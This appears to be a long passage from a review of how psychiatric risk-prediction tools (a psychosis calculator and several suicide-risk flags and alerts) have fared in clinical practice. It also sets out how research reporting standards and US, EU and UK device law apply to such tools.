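The psychosis calculator that Ford and colleagues adapted came from the South London and Maudsley trust, one of Europe's largest mental health providers. Oliver, Spada and colleagues (2021), in *Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry*, studied its use there for nearly a year. Each week the calculator scored new patients using their age, gender, ethnicity and diagnosis, so staff had nothing extra to enter. It flagged anyone whose predicted risk of psychosis within two years was at least 5%. The researchers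 then emailed the patient's clinician to recommend an assessment at a specialist clinic, and phoned if the clinician didn't reply.

| Stage | Patients | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 3,722 | |
| Flagged | 117 | 100% |
| Clinician contacted | 115 | 98% |
| Clinician replied | 89 | 76% |
| Still eligible for assessment | 71 | 61% |
| Referred | 39 | 33% |

Some losses occurred even earlier. When patients first arrived, 35% had records missing information the calculator needed, so it had to check again in later weeks.

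Oliver and colleagues received replies from 77% of the clinicians they contacted, which they regard as good adherence. But 30 of the 89 replies came only after a phone call. Emails alone produced replies for 51% of patients, and the first email for 29%. A hospital that automated the emails and dropped the calls would probably get a response rate closer to those figures. Naming the patient in the email, instead of giving a record number, raised the response from 38% to 59%. The response was 85% in the one borough where the project was publicised and 74% elsewhere, but chance could explain that difference.

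The most common reason for not referring a patient was that the patient was too acutely ill to attend a research assessment. Many of the flagged patients were already known to be seriously unwell. After exclusions, 84 of the remaining 88 had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a brief psychotic disorder, so a clinician could have found most of them from the diagnosis alone. The tool also flagged only 9 of the 38 patients who developed psychosis within six months. The researchers chose the 5% threshold to test feasibility and advise against using it in care.

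In the United States, Kaiser Permanente Washington put a suicide-risk flag in clinicians' appointment schedules at one mental health clinic. Patients already filled in the PHQ-9 before each visit, and if they reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days, the clinician was supposed to complete the Columbia scale, a structured assessment of suicide risk. The flag prompted clinicians to do the same for anyone whose predicted risk of an attempt within 90 days was at least 3%, regardless of their PHQ-9 answers. In *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care*, Richards, Yarborough and colleagues (2022) studied the 161 visits flagged over three and a half months.

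| Patient's answer about thoughts of self-harm | Flagged visits | Columbia scale completed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 57 | 54 (95%) |
| None or occasional | 75 | 10 (13%) |
| Questionnaire not filled in | 29 | 1 (3%) |

The old rule already covered the 57 patients with frequent thoughts, so the flag could make a difference only at the other 104 visits. Clinicians completed the scale at 11 of those, and might have done so at some of them without the flag. Richards and colleagues conclude that the flag was simple and cheap but not effective. Interviews with the clinicians suggest one reason. They had to turn on the flag's display themselves, and some never did, according to Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*.

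### Implementation outcomes and hybrid designs

Researchers have separate terms for the ways a tool can fall short. Reach is the share of eligible patients who get what the tool is supposed to trigger. Adoption is the share of clinics or clinicians who start using it. Fidelity is how closely they follow the intended procedure, such as completing the Columbia scale after every flag. Upkeep, often called sustainment, is whether use continues after the research team leaves.

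A change that improves one part of a prediction programme can worsen another. At HealthPartners, a health system in Minnesota and Wisconsin, case managers phoned insurance members in the top 2.5% of predicted suicide risk. They had trouble reaching people who were not already in the case management programme, so leaders limited the calls to members who had been active in it during the previous two years. A larger share of calls then led to a completed assessment, but the programme no longer tried to reach people outside care, which had been one of the reasons for making the calls.

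Hybrid trials study clinical benefit and implementation together. A type 1 hybrid mainly tests whether the tool improves outcomes and also collects information about its use. A type 2 hybrid gives the two questions equal weight. A type 3 hybrid mainly compares ways of introducing the tool and also collects clinical outcomes.

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a type 1 hybrid trial of a suicide-risk flag in more than 50 mental health clinics at HealthPartners, Henry Ford Health and Kaiser Permanente Northwest. In the stepped-wedge design, all clinics start with usual care and switch to the flag in random order, in up to three waves. Clinics that have not yet switched serve as the comparison. The main outcome is the rate of suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit. The researchers will also survey clinicians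 on whether the flag is useful, acceptable and feasible. They will count adoption as adequate if 75% of clinics start using the flag, and continued use as adequate if 75% are still using it six months after the trial.

Those benchmarks would miss the problem in Washington, where the clinic had adopted the flag but its clinicians mostly did not act on it, although the protocol does measure completed assessments separately. The power calculation is hard to follow because it assumes attempts after 0.6% of visits, yet the stated power is enough to detect an absolute difference of 1.5%, which is more than the whole rate. The 1.5% may refer only to flagged patients, who are expected to make up 4% to 5% of the total. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, and the team does not appear to have published results yet.

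### Pop-up or icon: the VSAIL trial

The Vanderbilt suicide model is now called VSAIL, for Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood. After running it without showing clinicians its predictions, Walsh and colleagues tested two ways of showing them its warnings in three divisions of the hospital's neurology department. Some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, and not all of these clinics screened every patient for it.

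From August 2022 to February 2023, the model scored each patient at check-in. If the predicted 30-day risk of a suicide attempt was 2% or more, the record system randomised the visit to one of two displays. In one, a window popped up over the record and an icon appeared in the patient summary panel. In the other, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and hovering over it opened the same window. From the window, the clinician could open a Columbia scale form or choose another kind of assessment. Neurologists had helped to design both displays.

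The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), by 561 patients to 71 clinicians.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only | Similar patients a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (7.7%) |
| Suicidal thoughts or attempts recorded in the next 30 days | 0 | 0 | |

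The trial by Walsh and colleagues gives strong evidence that neurologists respond to a pop-up and mostly ignore an icon. They describe the rate of choosing to assess as 18 times higher with the pop-up, but 18 is the rounded odds ratio (17.7), and the rate was about 11 times as high. The difference was also much larger than the 20% versus 5% they had planned for.

The study's design may partly explain the size of the gap. The system randomised visits, so the same neurologist could get a pop-up for one patient and only an icon for the next. A neurologist used to pop-ups may assume that no pop-up means nothing needs doing, which would make the icon look less effective than it would in a clinic that had only icons.

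In the pop-up group, clinicians documented an assessment after only 63 of the 121 decisions to assess. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have chosen that option just to close the window.

The trial had no group without the tool, so the only evidence on what clinicians do unprompted comes from the year before. Documented assessments were nearly three times as common with the pop-up as in that year, but half as common with the icon alone. The drop with the icon is more likely to reflect a difference in what the two periods counted than an icon that discouraged clinicians from asking. The trial's documented assessments, 63 with the pop-up and 11 with the icon, all followed a click in the software. At the previous year's rate, about 24 of the icon visits would have included an assessment without a click, and the trial's figures seem to leave these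 out. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that some assessments may have taken place regardless of the alerts.

The absence of suicidal events is better evidence about the accuracy of the scores than about the effect of the alerts. The average predicted risk was just over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. Prevention cannot explain why there were none, because the model predicted about ten attempts in the icon group, where hardly anyone got an extra assessment. With no events among 561 people, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.5%. In these clinics, a score of 2% therefore indicated a high rank rather than a 2% chance of an attempt.

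At the silent run's rate of one attempt per 271 high-risk patients, the trial would have had about two attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in eight. The trial's result for suicidal thoughts is harder to explain. Vanderbilt University Medical Center says that one in 23 patients flagged in the earlier testing later reported such thoughts, which would mean about 24 patients in the trial. Neurology patients may differ from the hospital's other patients, or their suicidal thoughts may have gone unrecorded. Of the 40 comments that clinicians typed into the software, 32 were about whether they had screened the patient and whether the result was negative.

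The trial was far too small to show whether the alerts prevent attempts. At that rate of attempts, a trial against usual care would need about 190,000 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction, and these clinics would take about 170 years to flag that many.

### When staff already know the patient

A correct warning adds little if clinicians already know the patient is at risk. *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built for Birmingham and Solihull, England, that estimates a patient's chance of a mental health crisis within 28 days. A crisis meant an urgent need for services such as emergency assessment or hospital admission. The model covered only patients who had already had a crisis. Its AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.736 for a simple decision tree meant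 to imitate doctors' reasoning.

Every two weeks for six months, four community teams with 60 clinicians received a list of the 25 patients with the highest scores. They reviewed 1,011 cases and returned a first form on 935. On 65% of these forms they wrote that they were already managing the risk, and on 15% that they had been in touch with the patient within the past week. They planned a new phone call or visit on 12%, the cases in which the list could have changed care directly.

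The main result is that clinicians found the predictions useful in 64% of cases. The published counts suggest that the 64% is a share of all answers ticked, and clinicians could tick more than one. Counted by form, the figure is 60%, because clinicians ticked "not useful" on 340 of the 856 second forms. One team ticked "not useful" on about 72% of its forms, and Garriga and colleagues could not find out why. Clinicians recorded disagreement with the prediction on only 7% of first forms, but they could do so only as a reason for taking no action. On the same forms, they rated 38% of the patients as low risk, though the model had placed them all in the highest-risk group.

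The clinicians said the list helped them try to prevent a crisis in about a fifth of cases. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether those crises would otherwise have happened. The teams asked to keep known patients on the list, so it may work better as a reminder of whom to see first than as a way of discovering people at risk. A trial should test it for that use.

Case managers at HealthPartners similarly complained that the model kept flagging people who already had all the help available. Some thought it was reacting to medication changes or additional staff, which were signs of progress for those patients. Clinicians in Washington were puzzled that patients with several past suicide attempts had not been flagged. They could not see which facts had produced a score, so they could not tell whether it was wrong or reflected something they had overlooked.

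A model that shows the reasons for its scores can be less accurate. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch service whose complex model predicted better than simpler ones but was harder for clinicians to understand. The service had not yet put the model into use and planned a small pilot in which clinicians would keep full responsibility for decisions. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS* (Ouaret Sorr and Ryland, 2026), 15 clinicians in the English health service tried the Oxford self-harm model on invented cases. They liked that it was simple and gave a percentage. Invented cases can show whether clinicians understand a tool, but not whether they will use it in an emergency department at night.

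### Alert fatigue, over-reliance and staff time

Alert fatigue occurs when staff get so many warnings, most of them false, that they dismiss them unread. The VSAIL trial was unlikely to detect it, because the 71 clinicians received only 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each. Their 42% response rate to such rare alerts does not predict how they would respond to several a day. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a 2025 review, found that none of the studies it covered had examined how many alerts staff could handle.

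One remedy is to set the cut-off so that the tool produces only as many alerts as the clinic can manage. A stricter cut-off flags fewer of the people at risk, but it may still help more of them if clinicians respond to a larger share of the alerts. The hypothetical suicide tool flags 5,225 patients, 250 of whom will attempt suicide. If clinicians respond to 42% of the flags, they assess 2,195 people, including 105 of the 250. Suppose a stricter cut-off flags 2,000 patients, 150 of whom will attempt suicide, and clinicians respond to 75% of the flags. They then assess 1,500 people, including about 112 who will attempt suicide. Nobody has measured how quickly responses fall as alerts increase in psychiatry, so a clinic would have to find its own figures.

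Repeated alerts for the same person cause a different kind of fatigue. Past attempts and old diagnoses stay in the record, so HealthPartners' lists kept including people whom case managers had just assessed. Leaders eventually let the case managers decide whether to repeat the assessment. Software could prevent many of these repeats by withholding a new alert for a set period unless the person's score rises.

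Over-reliance is the opposite fault, in which clinicians trust the tool so much that they stop looking for risk themselves. A neurologist might stop asking patients without an alert about suicide, although some of those patients will go on to attempt it. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how often clinicians assess unflagged patients before and after they start using the tool. Walsh and colleagues reviewed notes only for flagged visits, so their trial cannot show whether neurologists asked about suicide less often at the other 92% of visits.

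In the studies so far, clinicians have ignored scores far more often than they have followed them too readily. They may sometimes be right to ignore a score, but data from South London give no sign that clinicians were referring the patients at greater risk. Psychosis developed within six months in about 15% of flagged patients whom clinicians did not refer and 9% of those they did, though the first figure comes from only three cases.

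Staff can run out of time even when everyone responds. Stumbo and colleagues expect about 395,000 patients over two and a half years, so flagging 4% to 5% of them would mean assessing roughly 16,000 to 20,000 people. At half an hour each, that is only about 70 hours a year for each of 50 clinics. Safety plans, therapy and follow-up calls take much longer, and the clinicians whom Yarborough and colleagues interviewed worried that their services could not meet the extra demand. Where therapy already has a waiting list, flagging patients may change who waits without increasing the number treated.

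### Patients' consent, coercion and liability

Neither HealthPartners nor the Washington clinic told patients that a model had flagged them. Staff asked about suicide, as they might ask anyone in mental health care. At Vanderbilt, an ethics board allowed the trial to go ahead without patients' consent, because asking for it would have prompted a conversation about suicide and distorted the result. In Birmingham, the clinicians consented to the study, while patients had, on joining the service, signed a general form that mentioned predictive analysis of their records.

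Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, interviewed 62 patients from the two American pilots and a third health system that was considering the model. Forty-two reacted positively, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were against it. Thirteen raised, unprompted, the fear that contact prompted by a flag could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen patients, mostly different ones, feared coercive treatment or trouble with the law, and some of them had experienced forced admission or a police visit. Patients in the pilots did not know about the flag, so the interviewers could not ask what it was like to be flagged. The interviews therefore show that most participants accept the idea, which is weaker evidence than acceptance by patients who know they were flagged. More than half of the patients invited did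 not take part, and they may be less trusting.

One argument against telling patients about the score is that it might frighten them, while the question about suicide is harmless. But patients who find out later may stop confiding in their clinicians, and patients who know about the score can point out errors in their records. A clinic could address both concerns by telling all its patients that it uses their records to decide whom to ask about suicide, and by answering honestly when someone asks. HealthPartners did something like the second of these. In the rare cases when a new patient asked about a call, staff said they had a new tool for finding people who might need more support.

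Several clinicians told Yarborough and colleagues they feared they could be sued if a flagged patient died while they were off sick or before they could reach the patient. They wanted a rule for where their responsibility ends. For a similar reason, Walsh and colleagues consulted the hospital's lawyers before starting the VSAIL trial.

The two sets of fears worsen each other. A clinician who expects blame has reason to respond to every flag with the most cautious option, such as admission, which some patients dread. Richards and colleagues warn against letting these tools reinforce a "culture of blame". A pop-up may make this worse than an icon does, because it can record that the clinician saw the warning and closed it. A written protocol would help both clinicians and patients if it specified how many calls are enough, what counts as a proper assessment, and that a flag alone never justifies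 detaining anyone.

Most research on such obstacles is speculative. The systematic review *Real-World Implementation of Precision Psychiatry* lists 21 barriers and 17 factors that help, and draws heavily on surveys and focus groups. Hummel and colleagues describe the same problem in research on AI in health care generally, where many of the known barriers come from studies of hypothetical tools.

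### Before or alongside proof of benefit

Studying how to get clinicians to use a tool may seem premature when nobody has shown that it helps patients. The training is wasted if the tool turns out to be useless, and wider use spreads any harm it does. Successful introduction can also make a proper trial harder. The health systems working with Stumbo and colleagues wanted every clinic to have the suicide flag within the study period, which ruled out a lasting comparison group. The researchers concede that the stepped-wedge design is less rigorous.

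A trial of a tool that clinicians ignore cannot show whether the tool works. If only 11 of 104 patients get the assessment that the flag calls for, as in Washington, any benefit of the assessment shrinks to about a tenth when averaged over all 104, and a trial would need nearly 90 times as many patients to detect it. Three and a half months at one clinic were enough to find this problem. *Real World Implementation of a Transdiagnostic Risk Calculator*, the protocol for the South London study, gives another reason to start small. A service cannot plan staffing for a calculator until it knows how many flags and referrals to expect.

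The sensible order is a short study in one or two clinics to settle the display, the cut-off and how staff should respond, then a hybrid trial that measures both patients' outcomes and staff's use of the tool. Large campaigns to raise uptake should wait for the trial's result. Vanderbilt has done the first part, with a silent run and then a comparison of alert designs, which showed that an icon is not worth testing in a larger trial.

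The pop-up still has to be tested against no tool, but no single hospital could run that trial with suicide attempts as the outcome. Health systems would have to agree on one model and one response to its predictions, then pool their results. In *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not*, Xiao, Walsh and colleagues argue that the models are advancing faster than the shared ways of evaluating, choosing and maintaining them, and propose a federated network to close the gap.

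## Reporting standards and legal requirements

No official body yet offers the shared evaluation that Xiao, Walsh and colleagues propose. Journal editors decide what a paper about a model must disclose, regulators decide whether a company may sell the tool, and health services decide whether to pay for it. They look at different evidence, so approval from one is a poor guide to what the others would decide.

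### Standards for research papers

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items, including the source of the data, the number of patients and events, the handling of missing values, the model itself and its performance in important patient groups. An editor who enforces the list will catch a paper that gives an AUC without calibration, or that omits the model's formula, which the developers of most suicide models kept private. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that lets reviewers compare the completeness of reporting across fields.

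PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging how well a study was run, since a complete paper can still describe a bad study. An assessor answers 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, grouped into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The tool separates building from testing because poor building methods produce a poor model, while poor testing methods produce a misleading estimate of how good the model is. The questions cover leakage, predictors that clinicians would not have in time, and training data with an artificially high share of cases. All four domains also address fairness between patient groups.

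The other standards apply once clinicians see the predictions. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers small early studies of a tool in live use. Researchers report who used the tool, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed it and whether anyone changed the software during the study. Readers would then be able to see if clinicians mostly ignored a flag, or if developers kept retraining an app during the evaluation.

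The reporting guidelines SPIRIT-AI, for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI, for trial reports, were published in 2020. Under both, researchers name the software version, explain what happens when input data are missing or poor, and describe how the output feeds into the clinician's decision. Readers can then tell whether the tested tool is the one on sale. CONSORT-AI also covers any analysis of the tool's errors. In the PETRUSHKA trial, such reporting makes clear that the predictions came with a conversation about side effects.

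These are standards for describing and judging research, so none of them obliges anyone to run an external validation or a trial.

### The Vanderbilt suicide model under PROBAST+AI

Walsh and colleagues published how they built their model and how it performed on live records, so an assessor can complete both the development and evaluation parts of PROBAST+AI.

| Domain | Building the model | Testing it in the silent run |
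|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Confirmed attempters and adults with no attempt, so a fifth of the sample were cases | Adults at eligible visits over 296 days, at the natural rate of attempts |
| Predictors | Facts already in the hospital record | The same facts, scored at registration before anyone knew the outcome |
| Outcome | Reviewers confirmed attempts by hand | Diagnostic codes in the hospital's own records |
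| Analysis | Random forest with 3,250 cases; probabilities far too high for live patients | 129 attempts; recalibrated on one half of the run and checked on the other |

The selection of participants for model development raises concern because the researchers chose clear cases and clear non-cases. The analysis has a related fault, since nobody adjusted the probabilities to the true rate of attempts before the silent run. The predictors look sound, though an assessor would still want to know when the comparison adults' records ended.

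The live test is better because it used an ordinary caseload and clinicians could not see the scores. Its main weakness is the outcome measure, because the hospital's codes miss anyone who attempted suicide and went to another hospital or to none. The sample is also small for judging the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. If attempts were spread evenly, about 65 fell in the half that Walsh and colleagues used to check the recalibration, which is enough to estimate the ratio of observed to expected events only to within about 25%. Some patients in the live test may also have been in the training data, since both came from the same hospital. An assessor could reasonably rate the model's development as poor and the live test as fairly trustworthy.

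The assessor also rates applicability, which depends on the intended use. The silent run is close to ideal for a general hospital that wants to screen all its inpatients. It is less suitable for a psychiatric ward, because most of the patients came from elsewhere in the hospital and the AUC in the psychiatric part was 0.544.

PROBAST+AI includes a question on whether researchers avoided testing a model only on the data used to build it, but careful cross-validation within one trial satisfies this criterion. This is a limitation in psychiatry, where Chekroud and colleagues' models performed worse in other trials than in cross-validation within a single trial. A low risk of bias therefore means that the performance estimate is sound for one population, but does not show that it will hold in another clinic.

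### When the FDA treats software as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, gives the agency's current reading of the law, which does not bind the courts or companies. Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

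1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or published studies.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

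Software that assigns patients to biotypes from brain scans, classifies an EEG or analyzes raw gene sequences fails the first condition, so it is a device. MoodMon would probably be one too, since FDA lists software that diagnoses illness from recorded speech as a device. Most models based on health records meet the first condition, because questionnaire scores, past diagnoses and prescriptions are medical information.

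Urgency affects whether software meets the other conditions, because FDA considers that a clinician with an urgent decision has too little time to review the software's reasoning and is more likely to over-rely on it. FDA also treats a single specific output as a directive, but since January 2026 it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance gives examples but no test for deciding when one option is enough. This policy covers a tool that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking and blood pressure, but not the same tool predicting an event in the next 24 hours.

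FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing the algorithm, the data and the validation results in plain language, and by identifying patient groups in whom performance is untested or varies a lot. FDA sets no minimum accuracy, so a maker could in principle describe a weak test honestly and remain exempt.

Software that fails a condition needs FDA's permission before sale unless the agency exempts that type of device or chooses not to enforce the rules. Many software devices get permission by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, which seldom requires a randomised trial. FDA judges the evidence case by case. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that FDA withdrew its general guidance on clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026, but the document of 29 January still lists it among existing policies.

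Under a law that Congress passed in 2022, FDA can approve a device maker's planned updates in advance by authorising a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, such as yearly retraining on new patients, as well as how it will test each change, what result counts as a pass, and what harm the changes might do. It can then make those changes without a new application. The plan cannot cover a new intended use. Makers of exempt software can retrain it at any time without a plan.

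### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III. According to the Johner Institute, Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, an independent assessor called a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence.

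Manufacturers must carry out a clinical evaluation and keep collecting data once the device is in use. A class III device normally also needs a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people. The regulation does not require that study to randomise patients or to take place at a site not involved in the device's development.

The AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under guidance endorsed jointly by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI board (MDCG, 2025), an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if its device class requires assessment by a notified body. Most class I software is therefore not high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that represent the intended patients, look for bias and reduce it, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight and monitor performance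 after sale.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment adopted in July, sets a starting date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices. An earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to a separate list of sensitive uses, including systems for triaging emergency patients. A suicide-risk tool that sets priorities in an emergency department could therefore be subject to the earlier date, whoever built it.

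Under the amendment, a system already on sale before the starting date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason not to update an old model, even when the patients it is used on have changed. The European Commission must also specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it will relax because medical device law already gives equal protection.

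The amendment also allows makers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, provided that other data would not be enough and that they meet strict conditions on access and deletion.

The device rules may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some software to lower classes, which would remove the need for a notified body's assessment, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Because the AI Act's high-risk status depends on that assessment, software moved to class I would usually be exempt from both the assessment and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Council of the EU reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

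### British device law and the buyers

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates mental health software that has a medical purpose and sufficiently complex functions. MHRA's *Digital mental health technology* (2025) distinguishes class I products, which manufacturers self-certify, from products in class IIa and above, which an approved body must assess. British rules still follow older EU law that predates Rule 11, so decision-support software often falls in class I.

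Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor devices already on sale. The MHRA, the UK regulator, planned to adopt new rules for the period before sale in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. The new rules include fuller technical documentation and controls on misleading claims.

The most direct demand for evidence of benefit comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), not from device law. NICE advises the health service in England on what to use, and its evidence standards framework for digital products has covered AI since 2022. For tools that guide treatment, NICE looks for an experimental or quasi-experimental study, relevant to British care, that shows better outcomes. It also expects makers to consider health inequalities, show the benefit in practice, and agree with the buyer how to track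 performance over time.

NICE's framework is guidance, so a hospital can buy a product that falls short of it. Hill Dickinson's *Regulatory updates on digital mental health technologies* (2025) advises that health service providers must be able to justify their choice of technology with evidence. The providers' standard purchasing checklist covers clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. A product can pass these checks even if its model predicts badly. The United States has no national equivalent of NICE's framework, so each health system or insurer sets its own terms.

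### Where the rules leave gaps

| Check | Research standards | FDA, exempt software | FDA, devices | EU device law and AI Act | British device law | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Report it if done | Describe validation results | Case by case | Independent test data, not necessarily from another site | Case by case | Evidence relevant to British care |
| Checks by patient group | Report and appraise them | Describe known gaps | Case by case | Yes, for high-risk AI | Case by case | Consider inequalities and bias |
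| Learned subgroups persist over time | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Impact trial | Report it fully if done | No | Seldom | Not as a rule | Not as a rule | Comparative study for tools that guide treatment |
| Workflow evidence | Report it if studied | No | Usability testing where relevant | Usability and human oversight | Usability | Evidence from practice |
| Monitoring | No | No | Reports of harm; more under some approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

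No authority in the table asks developers to test whether patients stay in the same learned subgroup over time. TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI are for models that predict an outcome, which clustering algorithms do not do. MDCG advises manufacturers to look for subgroups in which a model underperforms, including over time, but it means groups defined by characteristics such as age or ethnicity. A company could therefore, without breaking a specific rule, sell a biotype test that assigns a third of patients to a different biotype six months later. A notified body or FDA reviewer might ask about this but is not required to.

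No device law in the table requires a randomised impact trial as a general condition of sale. The workflow evidence that regulators want is also narrow, because usability testing shows whether clinicians can read and operate a tool but not whether they will act on it during a busy clinic. The suicide flag in Washington was easy to use but rarely changed what clinicians did.

### A suicide alert that a hospital builds for itself

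A tool like Vanderbilt's, which a hospital develops from its own records and shows only to its own staff, meets FDA's first condition because it uses no images or signals. The remaining conditions are harder to judge. FDA treats long-term risks leniently but not 24-hour risks, and a 30-day risk falls between them. FDA also counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as a device, partly because the agency considers the decision time-critical. And a random forest gives a clinician no obvious reasoning to review unless the hospital also shows which facts raised the score.

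How a prediction tool displays its result could affect whether FDA regards it as a device. FDA regards software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and sends an alert. A pop-up that interrupts a consultation resembles such an alert more than an icon does. A hospital could therefore make regulation less likely by choosing an icon, but in the Vanderbilt trial clinicians ignored the icon and responded to the pop-up.

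The FDA has long declined to treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers when they write software solely for their own practice. It is unclear how far this policy applies to a health system with thousands of clinicians, and few hospitals seek FDA authorization for models they build. Since May 2025, a separate US rule has required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule covers tools that hospitals build themselves, such as Vanderbilt's model, which uses all three traits.

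European law has an exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The hospital must still meet the general safety requirements, run a quality system, review its experience with the device and explain why no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients. The device does not need assessment by a notified body, and the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that it is not high-risk under the AI Act's product rules. Britain is looser because its device regulations generally do not cover software that a health service body makes for its own patients, though the health service's own clinical safety standards do.

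In all three systems, a hospital can start using its own suicide model before anyone outside the hospital has checked its accuracy. The exemption suits a model that depends on local records, but a European hospital loses it if it supplies the model to a different legal entity. Sharing one model across a network would give researchers enough suicide attempts to study. However, the network would face more regulation than twenty hospitals each running its own untested model. The European Commission's proposal would make the exemption more flexible, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules* (2025).

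### An antidepressant selector for sale

One of FDA's examples almost exactly matches software that ranks antidepressants. The example software analyses a database of clinical studies and gives the doctor a prioritised list of depression treatments. FDA classes it as a device because the doctor cannot see the full study reports, and because the software does not identify the studies that best match the patient or show warnings from the drug labels.

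The guidance also describes nearly identical software for cancer drugs, which is exempt because it supplies the reports, the matching studies and the warnings. A company could therefore take its antidepressant selector out of the device category by adding these documents, without changing its predictions. The exemption depends on doctors reviewing the documents, but few will read trial reports during an appointment.

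The ranking method also matters. A tool like PETRUSHKA could list the 130 trials behind its comparisons between drugs, but its model of how patients fare on fluoxetine is based on the records of English patients, so there is no trial report to cite for it. With a neural network such as AID-ME's, it would be even harder to identify the studies that led to a given recommendation. If a company offered the selector directly to patients, it would be a device whatever method it used.

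In the EU the selector is in class IIa or higher, so a notified body checks its clinical evidence. From August 2028 it will also be a high-risk AI system, unless the company put it on the market earlier and has not significantly changed its design since. If the company added a newly licensed antidepressant in 2029, it would have to decide whether that was a significant change and, if so, meet every high-risk duty. In the United States, the same addition might need a new application even if the company had an approved plan for annual retraining.

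In Britain, the company might be able to self-certify its treatment-selection tool. The health service would then be the first to ask whether the tool improves patients' outcomes. A trial like PETRUSHKA would provide much of the evidence needed to answer that question, but a low cross-validated error would not. An American hospital could buy the tool based on that error alone.

### Whether entry rules should be stricter

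The first argument for stricter rules concerns the quality of the models. Moons and colleagues write that the use of prediction models is largely unregulated and that researchers published 381 prognostic models for covid-19 in the pandemic's first 15 months. Most clinics see too few suicide attempts to tell good models from bad ones themselves. Disclosure helps only those who read and understand it, and the FDA warns that people over-rely on automated suggestions. A model's faults can also cause harm for a long time before anyone notices, because a patient who wrongly gets a low score may never get a call.

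Opponents argue that heavy rules keep useful products from patients. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and so held back innovation. In Europe, companies have objected to having to comply with both device law and the AI Act. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the European Parliament wanted to fold the AI requirements into device law, but the Council preferred parallel rules and prevailed.

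The stronger objection in psychiatry is that a rule demanding proof of fewer attempts before any use would in effect ban suicide alerts, since a randomised trial of the imagined alert would need about 14,000 flagged patients. Clinicians would keep using unaided judgement or paper scales, whose predictive value is about as low and which need no licence. Tougher rules for products alone would also push hospitals towards homemade tools, which get the least scrutiny.

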